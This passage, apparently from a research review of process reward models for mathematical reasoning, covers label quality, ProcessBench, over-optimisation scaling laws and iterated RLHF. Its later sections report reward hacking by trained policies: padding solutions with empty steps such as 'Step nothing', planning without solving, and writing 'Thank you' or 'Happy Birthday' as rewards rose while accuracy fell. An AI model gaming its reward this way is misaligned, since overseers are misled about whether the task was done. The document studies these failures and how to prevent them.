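A policy trained on the verdicts alone averaged 36.9 percent after 240 cycles, 4.1 points below PRIME. Cui and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and PRIME added between 1.7 and 3.6 points. These gains are larger than the improvement of less than one point that Gao and colleagues got from their repaired step scores, although the models and tests differed. *MATH-SHEPHERD* did not include this comparison between a learned step reward and direct use of the answer key.

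### Frozen and updated reward models compared

To test whether updating the reward model mattered, Cui and colleagues used EurusPRM, which they had already trained on 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They froze it in one run and kept updating it in another, and measured how well it distinguished right solutions from wrong ones during both. The frozen model's accuracy started high but gradually fell as the policy trained. The updated model became more accurate, and the policy trained with it also did better on the test problems. The paper shows these results only as curves, but they are the most direct evidence that an outdated reward model limits a policy's performance.

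Why the frozen model got worse is less clear. Cui and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The policy's solutions may have become less like the ones EurusPRM had learned from, or the policy may have learned to write wrong solutions that score well. To separate the two, one could use the frozen model to score solutions from a policy trained only on the verdicts. If its accuracy fell there too, the policy couldn't have caused that decline by exploiting the scores. A better policy's mistakes may also be harder to spot, but the updated reward model faced a similar difficulty and still improved.

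In the main version of PRIME, the reward model starts as a copy of the policy, with no prior training as a scorer. It still did better than both versions of EurusPRM, which had already been trained on 500,000 examples. The team suspects that learning only from the policy's own solutions helped. The result also qualifies *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s advice that the reward model should be more powerful than the policy, since a model of the same size was enough here as long as it was continually corrected using the answer key.

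Updating the reward model brings in a lot of outside correction, because each cycle produces 1,024 solutions with new verdicts from the answer key or the test cases. The frozen reward model is trained on neither the new solutions nor the new verdicts, so the experiment can't show that a model would benefit from retraining on labels it had made without a key.

The standard version scores each batch before training the reward model on it. Updating the reward model on the batch first made the scores more accurate, but the policy's rewards during training stayed about the same.

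Later papers point out limits that updating the reward model doesn't remove. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that this type of reward model trains on complete solutions but has to score incomplete ones, a mismatch that would recur with every update. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME works only when outcomes are simply right or wrong. The actual restriction seems looser, since PRIME's reward for code was the fraction of test cases passed, but the method does need some automatic check of the result.

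### Why gains slow even with a current reward model

PRIME gained 12.2 points in its first 240 cycles and 2.9 in the next 352, about a sixth of the earlier rate. Its reward model was learning from new solutions throughout, so an outdated reward model can't fully explain the plateau.

PRIME-Zero, a variant that skipped the initial fine-tuning and started from the original model, stopped improving much even sooner, after about 50 cycles. Cui and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy's answers became less varied. The 7B version still overtook Qwen's own fine-tuned model on the mathematics tests within 32 cycles, and a 32B version overtook its counterpart within 16.

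Variety matters because the policy learns nothing from comparing solutions to a problem when they all receive the same verdict. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that four attempts include both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 88 percent when *p* is 0.5, but 34 percent when *p* is 0.9 and only 8 percent when *p* is 0.02. A policy that solves half of its problems on every attempt and never solves the other half would get no signal from the answer key, even though its accuracy is only 50 percent.

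In more severe cases, accuracy on the main test rises while the variety of solutions or performance on unfamiliar problems falls, which is called *self-improvement reversal*. The runs described here show this only in part. Training in *DeepSeekMath* did not change pass@K, while a reversal would have lowered it. The rStar-Math policy became worse at GSM8K while improving on harder problems, but the whole loss came in the first round, and later rounds recovered part of it. Mistral's 6.7-point drop on MATH in its second round under Zhang and colleagues' method is the clearest warning, because the average over three tests rose and hid it. A team would need to measure pass@K after every round to detect a loss of variety early.

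Problems that the policy never solves need a remedy other than an updated reward model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, collected training problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. They gave the model the correct answer (6, in the cookie example) and asked it to write steps that led there. They kept the steps only if the model could reach the right answer when given both the problem and those steps. Training began with all the steps in the prompt and removed them one at a time from the end, until the model had to solve the problem alone. The improved model could then write new steps for another round.

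EvoCoT takes all its rewards from the answer key and has no reward model. Its results show how much a repeated loop depends on the model it starts with. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, averaged over the two sets.

| Model | After GRPO | After EvoCoT as well | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.1 | 52.8 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 59.0 | 57.9 | −1.1 |
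| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 89.1 | +4.5 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 68.2 | 89.9 | +21.7 |

The first two models gained nothing, which Liu and colleagues link to the poor quality of the reasoning the models wrote. The filter can't remove all of this poor reasoning, because false reasoning that happens to reach the right answer will usually pass. R1-Qwen-1.5B gained the most, but its developers had already trained it on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Much of its gain was also specific to the training problems. On other mathematics tests, its average lead over SimpleRL, another method that trains on final answers, was only 2.1 points.

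## Checks on the quality of self-made step labels

When the process is repeated, each new policy learns from labels that depend on an earlier policy, so labelling errors can carry over from one round to the next. Researchers have compared these labels with human judgements of the same steps to find out how often the labels are wrong.

### A check on 160 easy steps

The *MATH-SHEPHERD* team marked 160 steps by hand, all from solutions to GSM8K training problems. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels agreed with the human marks 86 percent of the time, and agreement fell as the number of rollouts rose.

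This is a small sample of easy steps. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 81 and 91 percent. The overall agreement rate is also a poor measure of how many bad steps the labels catch. If 80 percent of the steps were good, a method that labelled every step good would agree with people 80 percent of the time.

The check also tested the method under more favourable conditions than ordinary use. The 86 percent came from a 70-billion-parameter completer, but the reward models learned from labels that the much smaller LLemma-7B made with eight rollouts per step. The large completer had also trained on the problems it was labelling. When the team trained a completer without the questions that the 160 steps came from, its labels matched the human marks much less closely. The team concluded that a completer does better if it has already seen the questions.

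Rollouts improved on older automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of a reference solution. The older methods agreed with human labels on 61 to 76 percent of steps, while rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter model agreed on 85 percent of the same steps. But the paper acknowledged that it had not determined how much the remaining errors harmed the reward model.

Agreement is much lower on harder problems. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen models as completers and compared the resulting hard labels with OpenAI's human labels for MATH solutions. Agreement ranged from 61 to 67 percent.

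### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test for reward models and other automatic checkers. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The checker has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is hard to class a valid deduction from a wrong step as right or wrong.

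One problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The first two steps of the solution correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), but the two have opposite signs, so the checker should name step three as the error.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see reference solutions. Three of them marked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if those three disagreed. The team dropped about 30 percent of the solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators had all agreed only 48 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore leaves out many disputed cases, which a labelling system would have to handle in practice.

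The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the checker correctly locates the error and *b* is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that passes every solution has *b* = 100 but *a* = 0, so it scores 0.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
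| *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s reward model, rollout labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a critique | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, asked for a critique | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, asked for a critique | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The models are all from 2023 and 2024. The reward model trained on human labels did far better than the one trained on rollout labels, though it also started from a newer base model. General language models, which could reason in writing before giving a verdict, did better still without special training as checkers.

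Later reward models wrote out their reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained *GenPRM* to analyse each step in words and test it by running code before giving it a score. With only 23,000 training examples, the 7-billion-parameter version outscored the best 72-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen team, which had scored 78.3.

### Rollout, model and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, used it to test what reward models learn from different kinds of label. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of four data sets, then measured each model's F1 score on ProcessBench and its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions to each problem in seven other benchmarks.

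| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH-SHEPHERD* rollouts | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts from newer models | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (the OpenAI collection) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows use the same solutions and differ only in their labels, so they make the cleanest comparison. Labels from a large model asked to read each step were better training data for finding errors than labels from rollouts. Human labels gave the best results from the fewest solutions, including on problems harder than the labelled MATH problems.

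The reward model trained on the newer rollout labels made both kinds of mistake. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in only 12.7 percent of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3 percent of sound ones. When trained on the large model's judgements instead, it found the first error in 24.7 percent of flawed solutions and accepted 97.1 percent of sound ones.

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders, apart from the older *MATH-SHEPHERD* data. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2 percent, higher than all four reward models. Someone who looked only at best-of-8 would still have picked the newer rollout labels, which were much worse than human labels for finding errors.

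### How right answers hide wrong steps

Best-of-N tests check only whether the chosen solution has the correct final answer, and on hard problems a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5 percent for GSM8K, 18.8 percent for MATH, 32.2 percent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent for Omni-MATH. A reward model that correctly gives such a solution a low score may therefore do worse on a best-of-N test than one that misses the wrong step.

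Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models located the errors in these solutions. In the 259 Omni-MATH cases, a reward model trained on *MATH-SHEPHERD* labels found the wrong step 1.2 percent of the time, or in about three cases, while the one trained on human labels found it 28.2 percent of the time.

Several published process reward models, including *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so ranking solutions by their lowest score often means ranking them by how plausible the answer looks. For reward models trained on rollouts, choosing solutions by the last step's score alone worked better than using the minimum or product of the step scores. This makes sense if the scores estimate the chance of a right answer, because the last estimate covers the whole solution. The minimum and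 product worked better for reward models trained on labels from people or the large judge.

A reward model can be good at selecting answers but poor at checking steps. The clearest example is a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which scored 68.9 percent in the best-of-8 test but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. The team's best process reward model, of the same size, scored 69.3 percent in the best-of-8 test and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

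### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

To train that process reward model, Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with the large model's judgements. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, they kept about 40 percent. A reward model trained on this smaller set found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the large model's labels.

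Filtering kept half of the initial three million solutions for the final models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 percent in the best-of-8 test, finally beating the majority vote by 1.4 points. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering.

The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it may discard the difficult cases a reward model would learn most from. It also relies on a 72-billion-parameter judge, so when the policy is small, the filtered labels depend partly on a larger model's judgement.

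### Repaired mistakes and spoiled good steps

Xie and colleagues divide label errors into false positives, where a rollout corrects a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, and false negatives, where the rollouts fail after a correct step. Their examples show how a reward model can learn both kinds of error. One trained on raw rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to decimal 23.

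Their first correction uses another language model to discount rollouts that explicitly repaired the step. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the rollouts, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0 to 68.2 percent with a checker of the same size, and to 71.0 percent with a 14-billion-parameter checker.

The second correction, aimed mainly at false negatives, uses the reward model. After training it, the team replaced any label that differed from the model's score by more than a set amount, then retrained the model. They did this three times, with cut-offs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of adding each correction.

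| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Repaired mistakes discounted | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Relabelled by the reward model as well | 57.4 | 75.9 |

The policy's single answers were right 72.7 percent of the time, and selecting answers with the reward model trained on raw labels gave lower accuracy than that. Both corrections to the labels together made the reward model much better at finding errors, but selecting answers with it still only matched a majority vote, which scored 75.8 percent.

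It is less clear whether relabelling reduced false negatives in particular. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, it raised accuracy by about 12 points on flawed solutions but only about two on sound ones. Some of the larger gain could come from fewer false negatives, since a checker that wrongly rejects an early sound step never reaches the real error.

Ding and colleagues got a similar improvement without a second model to look for repairs. They adjusted the labels for how often the completer solved each problem, and used soft labels for the two steps before the point where all its rollouts failed, because errors detected late often lie there. This raised the F1 score from 19.9 to 59.1, even though the labels came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they added labels from two other models, the reward model beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels on ProcessBench and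 in best-of-8 selection.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the hard rule with a test of relative progress. They divide the success rate after a step by the rate before it and call the step good if the result is at least 0.8. In the earlier cookie example, "4 × 24 = 86" cut the success rate from 0.625 to 0.125, a ratio of 0.2, so the step counts as bad. The hard rule had labelled it good because of one lucky rollout. Requiring every step to improve the success rate gave poor results, since a sound step may leave the rate unchanged or lower it slightly by chance. They also discarded about 51 percent of their candidate solutions because a language-model judge disagreed with at least one label.

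All three methods still need an answer key, and human labels still have some advantage. Gan and colleagues found that a reward model trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

### Training without step labels or an answer key

Gadetsky and colleagues removed the answer key as well, relying on the probabilities that a language model gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. To score the possibility that step *j* contains the first error, their method adds up the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step *j*:

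*S*(*j*) = log *p*⁻(*j*) + Σ log *p*⁺(*t*), summed over the steps *t* before *j*

In the failed cookie solution, suppose the model gives a plus probability of 0.95 after "Two dozen is 24", 0.3 after "4 × 24 = 86" and 0.6 after the final division. The probability that the first error is in step two is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, compared with 0.05 for step one, 0.11 for step three and 0.17 for no error. The method therefore picks step two without doing any rollouts.

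To get more reliable scores, they put about 13 solutions into one prompt, so that earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for later ones. They then trained a reward model to choose error positions with high joint scores. But the model could also get a high joint score by marking every solution the same way, such as with an error in every first step or no errors anywhere, so they penalised these patterns when they took up more than about three-quarters of a batch.

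The reward model and the scoring model both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On ProcessBench, the trained reward model averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the original model when it marked one solution at a time in the same way. The trained model also scored above the 40.1 that Zhang and colleagues got from their newer rollout labels with a smaller model, but below the 56.5 they got from human labels.

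However, the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, could already do better when it reasoned in writing. It averaged 52.2 when Zheng and colleagues asked it for eight critiques of each solution and took a majority vote. The unsupervised method thus seems to have made part of the model's existing ability available with less compute, since a reward model doesn't have to write eight critiques.

In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised model averaged 60.1 percent on three benchmarks, a version trained on human labels 60.0 percent, and the best of the other supervised models 60.8 percent. These gaps are too small for the test to compare the models well. As a training reward, the unsupervised model worked better in some runs than rewarding only right answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9 percent on MATH500 with the unsupervised model's rewards, compared with 80.1 percent without them.

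Gadetsky and colleagues take these results as evidence that a reward model's accuracy in finding errors only partly indicates how useful it is. This is a fair objection to relying on ProcessBench alone when the aim is more correct answers. But their selection and training tests also counted only final answers, so they do not show whether the policy's reasoning became sounder.

### Changing a solution without changing whether it is correct

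A reward model may also respond to features unrelated to correctness. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested this by altering solutions in three ways that shouldn't affect their correctness. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, reordered independent steps, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition".

The test used five generated solutions to each of 1,000 problems, with an error deliberately introduced into half of them. Removing unusable cases left 4,687. The test measured how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with correct final answers before and after each change, and how often a score rose by more than 10 percent.

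| Reward model | Original correlation | Drop with restated steps | Drop with reordering | Scores raised by restating | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH-SHEPHERD* | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |

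Qwen's model, trained on the filtered labels, had the highest correlation on the original solutions, but restating steps raised the scores it gave to nearly half of them. A reward model can therefore do well on ordinary solutions and still reward padding. Adding confident phrases had much less effect, lowering the correlation by no more than 0.02 for any of these models.

If a reward model averages its step scores, adding *m* restated steps that average *s* to *k* original steps that average *r* changes the overall score by *m*(*s* − *r*)/(*k* + *m*). For example, adding two restatements that each score 0.9 to three steps that average 0.6 raises the overall score from 0.6 to 0.72. With *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s model, restating steps lowered the average score slightly but still weakened the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness.

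The results for reordered steps are less reliable than those for restated steps. Annotators checked 500 altered solutions and judged that reordering had made the reasoning invalid in 11.3 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for restating. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions that the annotators found, but similar ones probably remain among the thousands nobody checked, and a reward model should score those lower.

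Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to judge correctness directly, was less accurate at the start, with a correlation of 0.340, but none of the changes lowered that figure by more than 0.014. Taking the lower of the reward model's score and this critic's score was the most balanced of the three defences the team tried, though it still missed many altered solutions.

### Better policies can produce more lenient labels

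In a loop where the policy writes its own rollouts, the label errors change as the policy improves. Consider a false step, and suppose the policy becomes better at noticing and repairing it. With eight rollouts, the labels change as follows:

| Chance that a rollout repairs the step | Chance of a good hard label | Expected soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 94% | 0.30 |
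| 60% | 99.9% | 0.60 |

The step is false in every row. The same improvement in the policy also makes a sound step less likely to get a bad label. If the policy's success rate from a sound step rises from 20 to 60 percent, the chance that all eight rollouts fail drops from 17 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The labels may therefore become more accurate overall even though more false steps get good labels.

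Comparisons between models broadly fit this account. *MATH-SHEPHERD* found that larger completers made better labels on GSM8K, which would be expected if its weaker models mostly mislabelled sound steps by failing to finish the solution from them. Xie and colleagues found almost no benefit from size with newer models and harder problems. Labels from the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruction models agreed with human labels 61.0, 61.0 and 63.1 percent of the time.

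Ding and colleagues found late error positions with a strong completer, which also fits this pattern. However, a completer's labels were more often right overall on problems it usually solved. These studies compared different models, so the size of the effect over successive rounds of one policy has not been measured.

The proposed corrections would also need updating as the policy improves. Discounting explicit repairs misses a rollout that uses the right number without an explicit correction. The relative-progress rule catches a false step only if the step lowers the success rate enough. If a strong policy succeeds 95 percent of the time before the step and 80 percent afterwards, the ratio is 0.84 and the step passes.

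A reward model trained on such labels barely penalises the policy for mistakes that it can repair. That may not matter much when only the final number is needed, but a false step in a proof or a worked explanation is itself a failure.

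## Experiments that optimise hard against a learned reward

Audits like ProcessBench test a reward model on solutions that were not written to fool it. But during training, a policy rewarded for high scores drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's answers throughout training, and paying people to judge that many is too expensive.

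### A large reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. A policy generated pairs of answers to general instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

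They then optimised the policy against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and graded the results with the gold scorer. The policy never trained on the gold scores, so a rise in the proxy score alongside a fall in the gold score was a clear sign of over-optimisation.

The design can't detect errors in the gold scorer. It also used one score per answer and no mathematics, so its curves are only indirect evidence of how step-level rewards behave.

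### How far best-of-N moves the policy

The team measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, this can be calculated exactly. Let *u* be an answer's rank among everything the policy might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. An answer of rank *u* wins if the other N − 1 samples all rank below it, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N*u*^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning answers:

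KL = log N + (N − 1) E[log *u*]

The average of log *u* for the winner is −1/N, which gives:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 256, this is 5.55 − 1.00 = 4.55 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

| N | KL in nats | √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

When N is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats of KL, so going from 256 samples to 60,000 takes 234 times as much computation but increases √KL by only half.

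### Where the true score peaks

Writing *d* for √KL, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-N: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α represents the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. Both constants depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

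The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the true score would peak at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. The whole gain would be gone by *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears when *d* is e (about 2.7) times as large.

The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

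Results on single questions are much less regular than the averages. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was a sponge. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

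Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so one can infer little about a safe KL value for one method from a safe value for the other. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given KL was about the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds elsewhere, the KL penalty in PPO and GRPO limits how far a policy exploits a reward model but does not make the reward model harder to exploit.

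Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold scorer.

### Why the score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Given a proxy score *s*, the expected true score is:

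*s* × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the expected true score rises by half as much as the proxy score, so optimisation still helps.

The true score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mainly blamed answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. A reward model for steps could make the same mistake if its training data contained few solutions with dozens of pointless lines.

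### What larger reward models and more data change

With the amount of data fixed, larger proxies gave higher true scores, and those scores fell less under heavy optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons raised the true score substantially, while training four times on 2,000 left it unchanged.

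A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. With the same proxy, the true reward of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation. The team tested only these two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers.

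The peak true gain grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for plain log *M* and 57.1 percent for a formula proportional to *M*. The slow growth is therefore more certain than the exact formula.

A simple model explains why growth is slow. Suppose the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of the answers in the comparisons is relevant to a new problem. A policy that moves at most *K* nats can gain no more than:

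σ √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The first limit comes from how far the policy has moved, and the second from how much can be learned from the data. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With *p* = 1 and no limit on *K*, the ceiling is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, an increase of 38 percent for a thousand times the data.

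A model that labels its own steps may produce extra labels easily, but by this formula they add little, even when every label is correct. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and did not train one by reinforcement learning.

### Does retraining the reward model remove the effect?

The reinforcement-learning formula gives a prediction for repeated rounds. Suppose *k* rounds each move the policy a distance *d*/*k*, with a fresh reward model every time and the same α and β. Adding up the gains gives:

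*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. The new peak is *k* times as far away and *k* times as high, so on these assumptions retraining postpones over-optimisation but does not remove it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold scorer compared the answers, and the team trained a new proxy before running PPO again.

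In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, a distance that best-of-N would need about 10^87 samples to reach. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that distance. Proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, but a small gap remained under every version of the method. Most versions improved little after the third round, so the gains did not keep multiplying in the way the formula suggests they would.

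How the team carried information from one round to the next mattered a great deal:

- Training each proxy on the pooled comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest data, or a sample of fixed size, gave lower true scores.
- Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second and never recovered.
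- Starting from a blend of old and new policies improved steadily on average, but could not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly.
- Averaging several rounds' proxies added little at 70 million parameters. Combining the larger ones came close to the results from pooled data.

These findings favour restarting from the original model, as rStar-Math does, over continuing with the current policy, as *DeepSeekMath* does. However, neither project tested the other's approach, and the findings come from very small models on general instructions.

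In every round, the gold scorer supplied new, correct comparisons of the latest policy's answers. PRIME also relied on new correctness labels from an answer key to keep its reward model accurate. A model that labels its own new solutions gets no such correction, so Wolf and colleagues' results are probably a best case for a closed loop.

### Padding a solution with empty steps

Policies have found much cruder exploits when rewarded with step scores. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues, a different team from the OpenAI one, trained a step-level reward model on rollout labels and added its raw scores to a reward for correct answers, so every extra step earned some reward.

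In one example, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" without doing either, and each scored above 0.9. It then continued with lines like "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The total reward reached 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5, less than 39 empty lines at 0.13 each.

The table shows the small Qwen2 model's accuracy on MATH with and without the team's two fixes, Clip and Delta, for both greedy and randomly sampled answers.

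| Reward used in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus standardised step scores, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus standardised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
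| Plus step scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on raw step scores cut accuracy to less than half its starting level within one pass through the data. Standardising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the collapse. Either repair prevented it and improved sampled answers by 0.9 to 1.4 points over training on correctness alone.

More obvious remedies were less reliable. The team tested a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length on deliberately padded solutions. With enough padding of certain kinds, both methods still gave some padded solutions a higher total than the original correct one.

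### Crediting only the worst step

To remove the incentive to add steps, Cheng and colleagues credited each solution by its lowest step score. They compared this rule with ordinary summing of step scores, using a reward model trained on OpenAI's human step labels.

When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30 percent, compared with 39.5 percent before training. The reward model scored opening remarks about how to approach a problem higher than the working itself, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. The reward model could also give negative scores, so the collapse wasn't caused only by every step adding to the total.

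The worst-step rule kept training stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer key for every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Worst-step score, no answer key | 45.6 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Worst-step score, key for a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

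(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a key, the paper gives an average of 49.3, but its five individual scores average 48.3.)

Step scores alone therefore did about as well as a full answer key, and reached the same accuracy on MATH with about 30 percent as many updates. But at update 270 the policy began to exploit the reward model in a new way. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and its reward rose as its accuracy dropped. The reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it found no error in responses that contained no solution. The same thing happened in every run that used only step scores.

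The figures in the table come from the best version of the policy saved during each run. Choosing that version required tests with known answers, because the learned reward was still rising when the policy failed. Without such tests, researchers would have had no obvious reason to stop training.

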